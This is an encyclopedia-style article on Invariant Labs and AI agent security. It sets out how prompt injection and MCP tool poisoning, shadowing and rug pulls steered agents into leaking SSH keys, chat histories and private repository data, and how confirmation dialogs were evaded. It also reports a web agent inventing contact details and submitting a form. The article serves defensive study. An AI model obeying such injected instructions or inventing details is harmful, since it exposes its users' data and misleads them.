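# Invariant Labs: the ETH Zurich spin-off on AI agent security

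## What was Invariant Labs, and what did its founders build before it?

Invariant Labs was a Zurich company that worked on the security of AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling software tools and acting on the results. Its researchers looked for ways an attacker could turn an agent against its user, published their findings, and wrote software that let developers inspect and restrict their agents. The company grew out of research at ETH Zurich and became an official spin-off of the university in August 2024. It is best known for describing "tool poisoning" in April 2025, an attack in which someone hides instructions to the model in a tool's description. Two months later the security company Snyk bought it for an undisclosed price, according to SiliconANGLE's *Snyk acquires Invariant Labs to expand AI agent security capabilities* (2025).

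### Agents, tools and prompt injection

A user might ask an email assistant to summarize the morning's messages and reply to the one from the landlord. A language model only produces text, so it cannot open a mailbox on its own. A program around the model provides tools for this, in this case functions that list the inbox, read a message and send a message. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, which contains the function's name and arguments, such as a recipient and body text. The program runs the function, adds the result to the model's input, and runs the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final answer instead of another call.

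A trace is the ordered record of such a run, made up of the user's messages, the model's messages, the tool calls and the tool outputs. Traces matter for security because an action that looks harmless alone can look suspicious in light of earlier steps. For example, this assistant routinely sends emails, but sending one to an unknown address right after reading a message from that address warrants checking.

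Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In the direct form, the attacker types to the model, as when a customer tries to get a shop's chatbot to break its operator's rules. In the indirect form, the instructions are in data that the agent reads. For example, an attacker who has the user's email address but not their password can send an email with instructions for the assistant to forward other messages from the inbox. When the user asks for a summary, the assistant calls the reading tool, the tool's output includes the attacker's instructions, and the model may then call the sending tool.

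Models have no reliable defence against this because of how they take in text. A model receives one long sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and computes from it how likely each possible next token is. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the stranger's email are all in that sequence. Developers insert markers to show where each part begins, and they train models to give the user's words more weight than a tool's output. This training makes successful injections rarer, but the markers are tokens like any others, and the preference for the user is a learned tendency that isn't guaranteed. The wording of a sentence also doesn't show whether the model should follow it. "Please send the invoice to accounts" is an instruction if the user typed it and information if it appears in an email, but a user may well ask the assistant to do whatever a colleague's email asks.

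In November 2024 the AI company Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. An MCP server offers tools and describes each one in text. An MCP client is the application whose model reads those descriptions and calls the tools. With MCP the email assistant could use a mail server from one supplier and a calendar server from another without custom code for either. The descriptions go into the same token sequence as everything else, so whoever writes a server also writes part of the model's input.

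### The founding

Invariant Labs came out of ETH Zurich's Secure, Reliable, and Intelligent Systems Lab (SRI Lab), led by Martin Vechev, a professor who works on programming languages, machine learning and security. The lab lists Invariant Labs as one of six spin-offs its members co-founded. Snyk acquired both Invariant Labs and another of the six, the code-analysis company DeepCode.

Invariant Labs' team page lists Marc Fischer as chief executive and Luca Beurer-Kellner as chief technology officer. SRI Lab's list of former doctoral students, however, describes Mislav Balunović as "Co-founder and CTO at Invariant Labs". Balunović probably held the post first. He wrote the company's July 2024 study of web agents. INSAIT, the Bulgarian research institute that Vechev founded, says in its profile *Dr. Mislav Balunović* that he joined the institute to work on AI for mathematics.

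Accounts differ on the role of the two professors, Vechev and Florian Tramèr, whose research at ETH concerns the security and privacy of machine learning. The company's team page lists both as advisors, but Snyk, announcing the purchase, named them with Fischer and Beurer-Kellner as the people who led the company. According to a June 2025 news item that survives in summary on an aggregator page, Parsers VC's *Invariant Labs*, the two professors founded the company in 2024 with three of their graduates, presumably Fischer, Beurer-Kellner and Balunović. Schmidt Sciences' *Florian Tramèr*, a profile by a research funder, describes Tramèr as both a co-founder and an academic advisor. Vechev probably held both roles too, though the evidence is thinner, since SRI Lab's list of spin-offs credits members of the group without naming them.

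The founding date is also a little unclear. Fischer (2024), in *ETH Spin-Off*, announced on 12 August that Invariant Labs "now is an official ETH Zurich Spin-Off". That date marks the university's recognition of the company as a spin-off, but research papers had carried the company's name since June, and its blog was running by July.

### LMQL: constraining what a model writes

Two years earlier, Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev had worked on the more general problem of getting language model output that another program can rely on. Their paper *Prompting Is Programming* (2022) introduced LMQL, the Language Model Query Language. An LMQL query looks like a short Python program. Its lines of text go to the model as a prompt, and a variable name in square brackets marks a hole for the model to fill. Ordinary code, such as loops and function calls, determines what comes next and can use whatever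 the model has already filled in. A "where" clause sets constraints on the holes. In one of the paper's examples, the model has to tell a joke whose opening question ends at a question mark and stays under twenty words.

The crude way to enforce a constraint is to let the model finish, check the result and start again if it fails. Every discarded token costs computation or money, so LMQL intervenes at each step instead. Before the next token is chosen, the software computes a mask, a list with a 1 for every token that may still come next and a 0 for every token certain to break a constraint. It multiplies the model's probabilities by the mask and rescales what remains so that it adds up to one. If $p_i$ is the model's probability for token $i$ and $m_i$ is the mask's entry for it, the new probability is

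$$p'_i = \frac{m_i\,p_i}{\sum_j m_j\,p_j}$$

In the paper's example, a hole must contain the name "Stephen Hawking" and so far contains "Steph". Only tokens that begin the remaining string, "en Hawking", may follow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives "anie" a probability of 0.60, "en" 0.30 and "e" 0.02, and spreads the rest over other tokens that do not fit. The mask removes everything except "en" and "e", whose probabilities become 0.30/0.32, about 0.94, and 0.02/0.32, about 0.06. The model can no longer produce "Stephanie", which was the most likely continuation before masking, whatever the prompt contains.

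LMQL derives the masks from the constraints automatically. For each part of a constraint, it tracks whether the value is final, may still change, or can only grow or only shrink. The number of words in a text can only grow, so once a twentieth word appears, a limit of "fewer than twenty" can no longer be met and there is no point in generating further. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues proved that the mask never removes a token that could still lead to a valid text. But some tokens that are bound to fail get through, and LMQL then has to go back and try another path.

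The paper compared LMQL with a standard Python interface that generated text in chunks and checked each chunk afterwards. "Billable tokens" are tokens a commercial provider would charge for.

| Task | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, LMQL | Billable tokens, standard | Billable tokens, LMQL | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd One Out (GPT-J 6B) | 33.33% | 34.52% | 1,179 | 861 | 27% |
| Date Understanding (GPT-J 6B) | 22.89% | 22.89% | 4,131 | 2,845 | 31% |
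| Question answering with Wikipedia lookups | – | – | 3,404 | 807 | 76% |
| Arithmetic with a calculator | – | – | 3,649 | 550 | 85% |

On the first two tasks, the larger model OPT-30B showed nearly the same savings and no change in accuracy. The savings came mostly from not having to stop, parse and resubmit the whole text each time a tool was needed. The models are long obsolete, and so is the price of two US cents per thousand tokens used in the paper's estimate of up to 6.2 cents saved per query. The 85% figure also comes from a single word problem, about a painter's monthly sales, which GPT-J got wrong. Constraints of this kind can guarantee the form of an output but not its correctness. In this case, the constraint forced the answer to be a whole number, but GPT-J gave 480 instead of 1,200.

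The paper's closest example to an agent is its Wikipedia task, which used ReAct, a prompting scheme in which a model alternates between written reasoning and actions. The query allowed two actions, "Search" and "Finish", and a mask prevented the model from producing any other. When the model produced "Search", the program looked the subject up in Wikipedia and added the result to the prompt. The company's later work kept the idea that a program outside the model sets limits that hold however the model responds to its prompt.

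LMQL restricted the text a model could write, whereas the guardrail rules that Invariant Labs later built restrict the actions an agent can take. A text generator can back up after a bad token with only some extra computation, but an assistant cannot take back an email it has sent, so an action has to be checked before it happens. Masking also needs access to the model's probabilities at every step, which a check on tool calls does not. OpenAI's interface gave only limited access of that kind in 2022, so the paper's main experiments ran on open models. The LMQL loop also put no constraints on the text that came back from Wikipedia. Because the loop could only search and give a final answer, hostile text on a Wikipedia page could at worst have spoiled the answer. If the same loop could send email, the unchecked text would become a route for indirect prompt injection.

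LMQL seems to be dormant. The last release announced on the project's site, version 0.7, dates from October 2023, and the newest post there is a February 2024 developer survey meant to shape the next major version. In May 2025, Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, recorded that the code had last changed on 3 June 2024 and that the repository was still open, with 120 unresolved issues.

### The web agent study of July 2024

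Invariant Labs' first close study of agents was about ordinary failures, not attacks. In *What we've learned from analyzing hundreds of AI web agent traces* (2024), Balunović examined the agent that then ranked first on WebArena, a benchmark of browser tasks on five websites. The agent, which used an algorithm called SteP, failed most of the tasks. Balunović focused on two of the sites, a map service (OpenStreetMap) and the administration pages of an online shop.

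Some of the agent's worst behaviour had simple causes. When asked to find a bar near a concert hall, it typed the same search about twenty times. The trace showed that the typing tool added new text to whatever was already in the search box, so each attempt garbled the query further, and the agent couldn't clear the box. Balunović changed the tool to overwrite the old text. The agent also clicked repeatedly on a dropdown menu because the benchmark's interface offered no way to select an option. A new tool that picks an option by its label fixed this.

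Other failures came from the model itself, and the fixes for these were less effective. When asked to write to a shop owner about a student discount, the agent invented a customer name and an email address, put them in the contact form and submitted it. When asked for the best-selling products of January 2023, it returned the current best-sellers from the front page. In both cases Balunović could only add instructions to the prompt, and he acknowledged that this did not fully solve the problem of invented details. A few failures were caused by flaws in the benchmark. For example, one task counted a product review as correct only if it contained the exact words "I am a loyal customer".

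After the fixes, success rose from 30% to 46% on the map tasks and from 24% to 31% on the shop administration tasks. But Balunović had also replaced the underlying model with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he had found to perform better than GPT-4o in the original experiments. The post gives no result for the new model with the old tools, or for the old model with the new ones, so it's impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from the fixes. At least one of the added instructions, the warning against answering dated questions from the front page, was written to fix a failure seen on the benchmark and might do little on other sites. The case for the two tool repairs doesn't depend on the scores, because no model could have chosen from a menu that the interface didn't let it operate.

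To find the dropdown problem, Balunović searched the stored traces for runs in which an action repeated at least five times and the agent's messages contained the word "combobox", the technical name for such a menu. He was checking traces against a condition after the runs had ended, to find bugs. The company's guardrail rules later applied similar conditions while an agent was still running, so that they could stop it.

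## How did Invariant Labs try to protect agents, and how were such defences tested?

In July 2024, the company also presented a way to check traces while an agent is still running. *AI Agents with Formal Security Guarantees*, a workshop paper by Balunović, Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev (2024), describes a program called a security analyzer. Before the agent executes a tool call, the analyzer compares the trace so far with a list of rules and raises an error if any rule applies. The developer can send this error back to the agent or use it to ask a person for confirmation (Invariant Labs, *Agents with Formal Security Guarantees*, 2024). Like LMQL's masks, the rules work outside the model.

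### Rules over traces

A rule consists of a set of variables $V$ and a set of conditions $C$. Each variable can stand for any event in the trace $t_1, \dots, t_n$. The rule applies if there is some way of assigning events to variables that makes every condition true:

$$\exists f: V \to \{t_1,\dots,t_n\} \ \text{ such that } \ c(f(v_1),\dots,f(v_k)) = 1 \ \text{ for all } c \in C$$

A condition can test which tool the agent called and with what arguments, or run any Python function, such as a detector for personal information. The flow operator, `a -> b`, is true when event a comes before event b. For example, a rule against running code after reading email needs two variables, one for a call that reads email and one for a later call that executes code. The analyzer checks every pair of tool calls in the trace and raises the error if any pair matches.

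The paper's main example is an agent that reads customer feedback from a spreadsheet and sends its owner a Slack message about the five most negative comments. Outsiders can attack this seemingly internal task because they can write feedback, and because Slack automatically fetches the page behind any link in a message to show a preview. An attacker can submit feedback that tells the agent to add a link to its summary, with the spreadsheet's contents encoded in the web address. When the message arrives, Slack requests that address from the attacker's server without the owner clicking on anything, and the server's log then contains the spreadsheet's contents. Balunović and colleagues made this attack work on two widely used agent systems, whose providers then fixed the problem.

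Reduced to Google Sheets, the rule that blocks the leak looks like this:

```
raise "Possible data leak" if:
    (out: ToolOutput) -> (call: ToolCall)
    out.tool is tool:gsheets_read
    call is tool:send_slack_message({ link_preview: true })
```

Here `out` matches the spreadsheet's contents and `call` matches the Slack message. The contents came first and previews are on, so the analyzer raises an error before the message goes out. The rule does not depend on how the injection is worded. The agent can still send its summary with previews switched off.

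The alternative at the time was a classifier trained to recognize injections. Balunović and colleagues tested one from the company ProtectAI on five feedback comments. It flagged a harmless comment that mentioned a token and missed the one that contained the injection. Five comments are far too few to estimate an error rate, but an attacker needs only one injection to get through.

The company then invited the public to attack a similar agent in August 2024. Players submitted feedback to an agent that summarized it for a Discord channel, and tried to extract a password from another customer's comment. Invariant Labs' *Cracking the Code* (2024) reports 15,894 submissions at the playground level, where players could see the summary, 2,230 at the easy level and 808 at the hard level. The channel was private at the easy and hard levels. Players tried Discord commands and asked the agent to message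 them, without success, until many found that Discord fetches link previews. At the hard level, the agent ran only every six hours and read everyone's feedback together, so players also had to compete with each other. Some planted fake passwords, and one winner submitted prompts seconds before and after each run to be both first and last in the agent's input.

### Guardrails, and what the guarantee covers

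In April 2025 Invariant Labs released the rule system as a product called Guardrails. Developers route their application's traffic with model providers and MCP servers through a companion proxy, Gateway, which enforces the rules by checking them before and after each request. They use a third program, Explorer, to inspect traces and try out rules. The sample rules covered leaked API keys, personal information in emails, copyrighted code and agents that repeat the same status check too many times.

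The workshop paper had promised a "formal guarantee that none of the rules specified in the policy are violated". That guarantee covers the rules as written, and rules are easy to get wrong. Invariant Labs' *Invariant Guardrails*, the project's page on the Python package index, opens with a rule meant to stop an agent from emailing outsiders after it has read the user's inbox. The rule identifies outside addresses with the pattern `.*@[^ourcompany.com$].*`. In this notation, square brackets starting with ^ match one character that is not in the list. Read literally, the pattern only tests whether the first character after the @ sign appears in "ourcompany.com$".

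The rule blocks an email to a gmail.com address because the domain's first letter, g, isn't in the list, but it allows one to attacker.com because a is. It would also miss outlook.com and yahoo.com. A developer who tested it with one colleague's address and one Gmail address would get the right result both times. The April announcement has the same faulty pattern, but also a different rule that correctly excludes the company's domain.

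Two example rules in the workshop paper have their conditions backwards. One is meant to stop the agent from running risky code after it visits an untrusted website, but its pattern matches the trusted site. The other is meant to allow an email about a document with personal information only if it goes to the document's owner, but it raises the error when the recipient is the owner. These are illustrations that the developers may never have run. Still, the language's designers made these mistakes, and a customer writing rules for dozens of tools would probably make more.

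Despite its name, the flow operator checks only the order of events, not whether data moved between them. Within a single trace, the agent must read a spreadsheet before it can post the contents to Slack, so checking the order catches every leak between the named tools. But the rule also blocks unrelated messages, such as a link to a lunch menu posted after the agent reads a sheet. If the agent saved the contents to a file in an earlier run and now reads them back with a tool that the rule doesn't name, the rule doesn't apply.

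A rule that relies on a classifier can fail when the classifier is wrong. For example, a sample rule on the package page blocks email after a website visit only if a prompt injection detector gives the page a score above 0.7, so it doesn't stop an attacker whose page evades the detector. Without that condition, the rule would be much harder to evade, but the agent could no longer email anyone after reading a web page.

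The workshop paper tested the analyzer on a handful of examples. It doesn't report how many attacks the analyzer stopped or how many legitimate actions it blocked, which a developer would need to know to weigh that choice.

### AgentDojo

The company's researchers had already helped build a benchmark that measures both. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a joint project of ETH Zurich and Invariant Labs, provides four simulated environments in which an agent works with email, bank accounts, travel bookings or Slack channels. The environments keep state, so later tool calls reflect any emails the agent has sent or money it has transferred. Each environment has a set of ordinary user tasks and a set of attacker goals. A test case pairs one user task with one attacker goal and places the attacker's text where the agent will come across it, for instance in a web page or a bill.

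| Environment | User tasks | Attacker goals | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

The benchmark has since grown to 949 cases in version 1.2.1, according to *SecOPD* (2026), and all of the growth is in Workspace, which now has 560.

AgentDojo uses ordinary code to check whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attacker's goal was achieved. If that goal is to have a security code emailed to a certain address, a function checks the simulated mailbox for that email. Some earlier benchmarks used a language model as the judge, but an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too. AgentDojo reports three numbers. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack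 is the share of test cases with an injection in which the agent still completes the user's task correctly. The attack success rate is the share of those cases in which the attacker's goal is achieved.

The 2024 results are now mostly of historical interest. The paper's introduction reports that the models solved less than 66% of tasks without an attack, but its full results list 69.0% for GPT-4o and 78.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the lower figure probably comes from an earlier version. The most effective attack, a note posing as an important message from the user, succeeded in 57.7% of cases against GPT-4o, compared with 5.4% for the older trick of telling the model to ignore its previous instructions. In the Slack environment, where attackers controlled much of what the agent read, the success rate was 92%. Weak models could look safe because they were incompetent. Attacks on Command R+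 succeeded less than 1% of the time, but it also completed only a quarter of the user tasks.

The best of the defences was tool filtering, which cut attack success to 7.5%. Before reading any outside data, the model chooses the tools it needs for the user's request, and the program disables the rest. An agent summarizing emails gets the tool for reading them but not the one for sending, so an injected request to forward messages fails. Filtering can't help when the user's task needs the same tools as the attack, which was true of 17% of the cases. An agent that pays a bill, for example, must be able to send money. Filtering also fails when the agent can't know which tools it needs until it has read something.

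*Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) compares these defences with newer ones. All its figures are for GPT-4o, but they combine new runs with previously published results. Its figure for tool filtering differs slightly from the 7.5% above.

| Defence | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| Injection detector | 41.5% | 21.1% | 8.0% |
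| Repeating the user's request | 85.5% | 67.3% | 27.8% |
| Tool filtering | 73.1% | 56.3% | 6.8% |
| CaMeL | 53.6% | 54.5% | 0.0% |
| Sanitizer | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0.0% |

CaMeL turns the user's request into a program before the agent reads any outside data. The sanitizer, Bhagwatkar and colleagues' own defence, is just a second language model that deletes suspicious instructions from tool outputs. They took its perfect score partly as evidence of problems with the benchmark. They argued that AgentDojo and similar tests had bugs, flawed metrics and, above all, weak attacks.

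### Stronger attacks and newer models

Debenedetti and colleagues warned in 2024 that a fixed set of attacks would not be enough to test defences, and designed AgentDojo so that others could add attacks tailored to a particular defence. Many developers of defences still reported results only against the built-in attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) showed how much this mattered in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The team, which included Tramèr and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get forbidden output). Their automated attacks generated a text, scored the result, and revised the text based on the score.

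On AgentDojo, two prompt-based defences, marking off untrusted text and repeating the user's request, had kept the success rate of the built-in attacks as low as 1%. The adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Three of the four detectors let through more than 90% of attacks, and the fourth, PIGuard, let through 71%. The attacker was strong because the search had access to the detectors' confidence scores. But none of the twelve defences limited the agent's tools in advance or applied fixed rules to its actions, so the results are weak evidence about tool filtering or Guardrails.

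*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested defences of that sort against a weaker attacker, who learns only whether an injection worked and gets six rounds of revision. On GPT-4o-mini, the success rate of attacks against PIGuard rose from 0% to 28%. Defences that restrict the agent's actions mostly held up better but reduced benign utility. DRIFT, which holds the agent to a plan and uses a model to approve changes, let through 6.4% of attacks on GPT-4o-mini and lowered benign utility by 18 percentage points. Attack success also depended on the user's request. With PIGuard in place, attacks succeeded in 17.3% of cases where the user had spelled out the action and its details, and in 54.2% where the user had left the choice of action to the content, as in "do everything on my to-do list". An injection can pass as another item on such a list.

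The built-in attack barely works on newer models. Ma and colleagues measured a 0.3% success rate on Claude Haiku 4.5 without any defence. The model's hesitancy may be part of the reason. *Render Before Reading* (2026) recorded no successful attacks on the same model under the default prompt, but found that it often put off financial actions when details were missing. Training on the attack itself is another likely reason. In *AgentDyn* (2026), Li, Wen and colleagues suspect that the developers of the GPT-5 and Claude 4 families trained those models on widely used attack wordings.

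Tailored attacks succeed somewhat more often. On Li and colleagues' own benchmark, they raised the success rate from 0.9% to 3.0% on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 5.0% to 5.6% on GPT-5.1. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) reports that an automated search against GPT-5 on 80 AgentDojo pairs had a success rate of about 5%, and 30% when the attacker gets four independent attempts. (The two figures can't describe the same attempts, since four at 5% would give at most 20%.) Against the smaller open model Qwen3-4B, attacks succeeded 45.2% of the time. Newer models are clearly harder to attack, but an attacker who can send a thousand emails can still succeed with a low success rate.

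### Are the tasks realistic?

Li and colleagues criticise AgentDojo mainly for its user tasks. By their count, only 6 of the 97 require the agent to change its plan along the way. A defence that makes the agent stick to its first plan and ignore every instruction it reads therefore loses little on the benchmark. In real use, a website may tell the agent to log in first or to enter a code that has just arrived by email, and the agent has to comply to finish the job. Li and colleagues also object to where some injections appear. In one task, the malicious text is in the body of a friendly user's own website, where an outsider could not normally write.

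Their benchmark, AgentDyn, has 60 tasks that all require replanning and all contain helpful instructions from third parties. GPT-4o completed 53% of them without a defence, 8% with tool filtering and none with CaMeL. AgentDyn is close to the opposite extreme from AgentDojo, since its tasks were chosen because they can't be planned in advance, and a defence that fixes the plan at the start is bound to fail on them. How much such defences would reduce task completion in practice depends on how often users make requests of this type, which neither benchmark measures. The survey *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) found the same lack of context-dependent tasks across the benchmarks it reviewed, and recommended judging the agent's whole sequence of actions instead of only the final state.

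### Designing agents that injections can't steer

In June 2025, Beurer-Kellner and Fischer directly addressed how defences make agents less useful, in a paper with co-authors from ETH Zurich, EPFL, IBM, Google, Swisscom and other institutions. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) argues that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees as long as they run on current kinds of language model, and proposes building more limited agents. Its central principle is that once an agent has read untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger a harmful action. The paper describes six patterns for achieving this, each of which rules out some useful work.

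| Pattern | How it works | What the agent can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Handle requests outside the list, or react to results |
| Plan-then-execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads untrusted data | Change the plan because of something it reads |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without harmful tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Tasks that don't split into separate documents and simple answers |
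| Dual LLM | One model calls tools but sees untrusted data only as named variables; another reads the data but has no tools | Choose its next step from the content of the data |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program in advance, which then processes the data | Take steps that the program doesn't provide for |
| Context-minimization | The system deletes the user's prompt once the model has turned it into, for example, a database query | Use details of the prompt that the query left out |

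One of the paper's ten case studies is an email and calendar assistant. A user might ask it to reply to an email with the information the sender wants, using other recent emails. The simplest protection is to show the user each message before it is sent. This is easy on a desktop but awkward on a smartwatch, and even a careful user won't notice data hidden in non-printing characters.

With plan-then-execute, the assistant decides at the start to read the email, search the inbox and send one reply to the sender. An injection can't make it delete messages or send another email. But the sender's email still influences what the assistant searches for and writes, so a malicious sender could get confidential information in the reply. The dual LLM pattern has a similar gap, because the model that drafts the reply receives both the attacker's text and the private emails. That model has no tools,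 but the other model sends its draft without reading it.

The link-preview leak gets through plan-then-execute for the same reason. The agent reads the spreadsheet, summarizes it and posts to Slack as planned, and only the text of the summary changes. A rule against link previews stops that leak if someone has thought to write it. The patterns and the rules can therefore complement each other, since a fixed plan blocks actions nobody anticipated and a rule can restrict the contents of an action the plan allows.

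Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect the patterns to make an email assistant only slightly less useful, because it "should not be receiving new instructions from untrusted data". In one AgentDyn request, however, the user says that a colleague has emailed about updating a code repository and asks the agent to follow the colleague's instructions. An agent can't do this if it has to decide on its tool calls before opening the email, because following the instructions means letting the email's author choose some of its actions.

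## What weaknesses did it disclose in the Model Context Protocol?

In April and May 2025, Invariant Labs published three demonstrations of attacks on agents that use MCP. The first depended on the user installing a malicious server. In the last, every tool the agent used was genuine, and the attacker only had to post on a public website.

### Tool poisoning

An MCP client's model reads each tool's full description, but many clients showed users only the tool's name or a short summary. In *MCP Security Notification*, published by Invariant Labs on 1 April 2025, Beurer-Kellner and Fischer showed how an attacker could use the part users didn't see to give the model instructions, a technique called tool poisoning. The attacker has to control a server that the user has connected, but doesn't need to break into the user's computer.

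Invariant Labs tested two attacks on Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. In the first, a server offered a tool called "add", which took two numbers and a "sidenote". The tool's description contained instructions for the model to read two files, pass their contents as the sidenote, and distract the user by explaining the mathematics of addition. The files were Cursor's configuration file, which often holds credentials for other MCP servers, and the user's private SSH key, which can give access to remote computers. When the user asked for a sum, the agent read the files and sent their contents to the server. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but even the expanded dialog didn't show the key.

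Beurer-Kellner also described the experiment on a personal website. The code there requests the public half of the SSH key, which isn't secret, although Beurer-Kellner writes that the agent read the private key. The configuration file appears in both versions, and leaking it alone could do serious damage. The test server ran locally and its tool only returned the sum, so no outsider received the data, but a real attacker's server could have forwarded it anywhere.

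The second experiment demonstrated tool shadowing, in which one tool's description changes how the agent uses another, trusted tool. This time, Cursor was connected to both the malicious server and a trusted server with an email tool. In the description of "add", the attacker claimed that all emails had to go to a certain address for technical reasons. When the user asked the agent to email someone else, it sent the message to the attacker's address and didn't mention the change. The address was visible only in the arguments of the tool call. This attack works even if the agent never calls the malicious tool.

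Beurer-Kellner argued that even careful users could fall victim to a rug pull, in which the server's owner changes a tool's description after the user has approved it. Someone could publish a useful tool, wait for people to adopt it, and add the hidden instructions weeks later.

Beurer-Kellner and Fischer proposed three remedies:

- Clients should show users the full descriptions and make clear which parts the model can see.
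- Clients should pin the approved version. For example, a client can store a hash of the description, a short fingerprint that changes when the text changes, and compare it with the current one before using the tool.
- Developers should put stricter barriers between servers, so that one server can't influence how the agent uses another's tools or data.

Pinning is the easiest of these to automate, and it stops rug pulls that alter the description. It doesn't help if the description was already malicious when the user approved it, or if the attack arrives in a tool's output. Showing the descriptions helps only users who read them. Barriers would address shadowing directly, but they are hard to build because the model reads every server's descriptions in one input.

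The security company Trail of Bits was working on the same weakness. Its *Jumping the line*, published on 21 April 2025, called it "line jumping" and noted that others called it tool poisoning. It pointed out that MCP relies on users approving each tool call, but a tool's description affects the model as soon as the client connects. In its example, a description claimed that the user's operating system required a certain prefix before every command. The prefix actually made the user's home directory readable and writable by every account on the machine. A user who asks an assistant for help with unfamiliar commands may well approve a command with that prefix.

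A second post, Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history*, described a tool that does nothing suspicious until the user types a common phrase such as "thank you". The model then sends the whole conversation to the attacker's server. In July, Trail of Bits implemented pinning in a program that sits between any MCP client and server and records the descriptions from their first use. It announced the program in *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025).

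### The WhatsApp demonstration

On 7 April Beurer-Kellner and Fischer combined shadowing with a rug pull in Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025). In their scenario, a user has connected an agent to a genuine server for reading and sending WhatsApp messages and to an attacker's server that offers a fact of the day. When the attacker's server first starts, its tool has a harmless description, which the user approves. The second time it starts, the description contains instructions to replace the recipient of the next WhatsApp message with the attacker's number and to add the results of any earlier request to list the user's chats. The clients didn't notify users of changed descriptions, so the user had no reason to review the tool again.

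Cursor still asked the user to confirm the message, but the dialog was misleading. It showed the recipient only as a phone number, which a user who relies on a contact list might not recognize as wrong. The message seemed to be a short greeting, because a long run of spaces pushed the stolen data past the right edge of the box and Cursor hid the scroll bar. WhatsApp's encryption didn't protect the data, since the user's own account sent it to the attacker. Isolating the malicious server from the rest of the computer wouldn't have helped, because the attack needed only the server's description.

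Beurer-Kellner and Fischer wrote that the attack could leak the user's entire chat history "when in context". The qualification is needed because the instructions only covered chats the agent had already listed.

On 9 April, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) asked in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems* what would happen if an attacker sent the user a WhatsApp message containing instructions. Invariant Labs added a test of this attack to its post the same day. The attacker needed only the user's phone number, and the malicious text reached the model when the agent listed recent chats. In the test, Cursor leaked the phone numbers of the user's recent contacts.

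This version was harder to make work. The instructions from the first experiment failed until Beurer-Kellner and Fischer preceded them with text imitating the end of a message record, so that the instructions no longer looked like part of the message. They suggested that models' training might lead them to give tool outputs less authority than tool descriptions, or that outputs might be less prominent in the model's input.

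Later evidence casts some doubt on the second explanation. In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) put attacks written for tool outputs into tool descriptions, where almost none worked. They supposed that outputs are more prominent because they come last in the input. In both tests, an attack written for one position failed in the other, so the results may reflect how well the text suited its position more than which position is more dangerous.

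### The GitHub demonstration and toxic flows

The third demonstration, Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), appeared on 26 May. GitHub is a website where developers keep code in public or private repositories, and its official MCP server lets an agent read and change them. Anyone with an account can usually open an "issue", such as a bug report, on a public repository, and the attacker needed to do only that.

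Marco Milanta and Beurer-Kellner set up a demonstration account with a public repository for a Pac-Man game and several private repositories. They then posted an issue on the game's repository, in which they asked for more information about its author, including a list of the author's other repositories, and claimed that the author didn't care about privacy. When the user asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues, the agent read the private repositories and opened a pull request (a proposed change to the code) on the public one. The pull request revealed the names of private repositories, the user's plan to move to South America, and the user's salary. The client, Claude Desktop, required confirmation of each tool call by default, but Milanta and Beurer-Kellner noted that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop checking.

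Invariant called this a toxic agent flow, in which an injection causes a harmful sequence of tool calls, though each call can be legitimate on its own. Here, the user had allowed the agent to read issues, read private files and open pull requests, and the harm came from doing all three in sequence. Checking the tools' descriptions for hidden instructions would have found nothing.

Willison (2025) described a similar idea in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warning that an attacker can steal data from any agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The trifecta is a set of abilities, while a toxic flow is a particular sequence of actions that uses them. Toxic flows also include harm other than leaks, such as running malicious code. In a note on the GitHub case, Willison observed that one might expect users to create this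 combination by installing several servers, but GitHub's server had all three abilities by itself.

Milanta and Beurer-Kellner proposed limiting the agent to one repository per session. Their Guardrails rule raises an error if two calls in a trace name different repositories or owners. After reading the game's issues, the agent could no longer open the private files. But it couldn't copy a bug fix from one project to another either, or update an app after changing a library the app uses. The user would have to start a new session and carry the information over. The rule could also miss tools such as a search across all repositories, which may not take a repository's name as an argument and could still reveal the names of private ones.

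In a discussion of the post on the forum Hacker News, also titled *GitHub MCP exploited*, one commenter suggested a less restrictive rule that would mark a session as tainted once the agent has read private data, and then prevent the agent from writing anything to a public place. The agent could still work across several private repositories, but it couldn't use a private repository to help write a public reply, even if the user wanted it to.

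### Was it a vulnerability?

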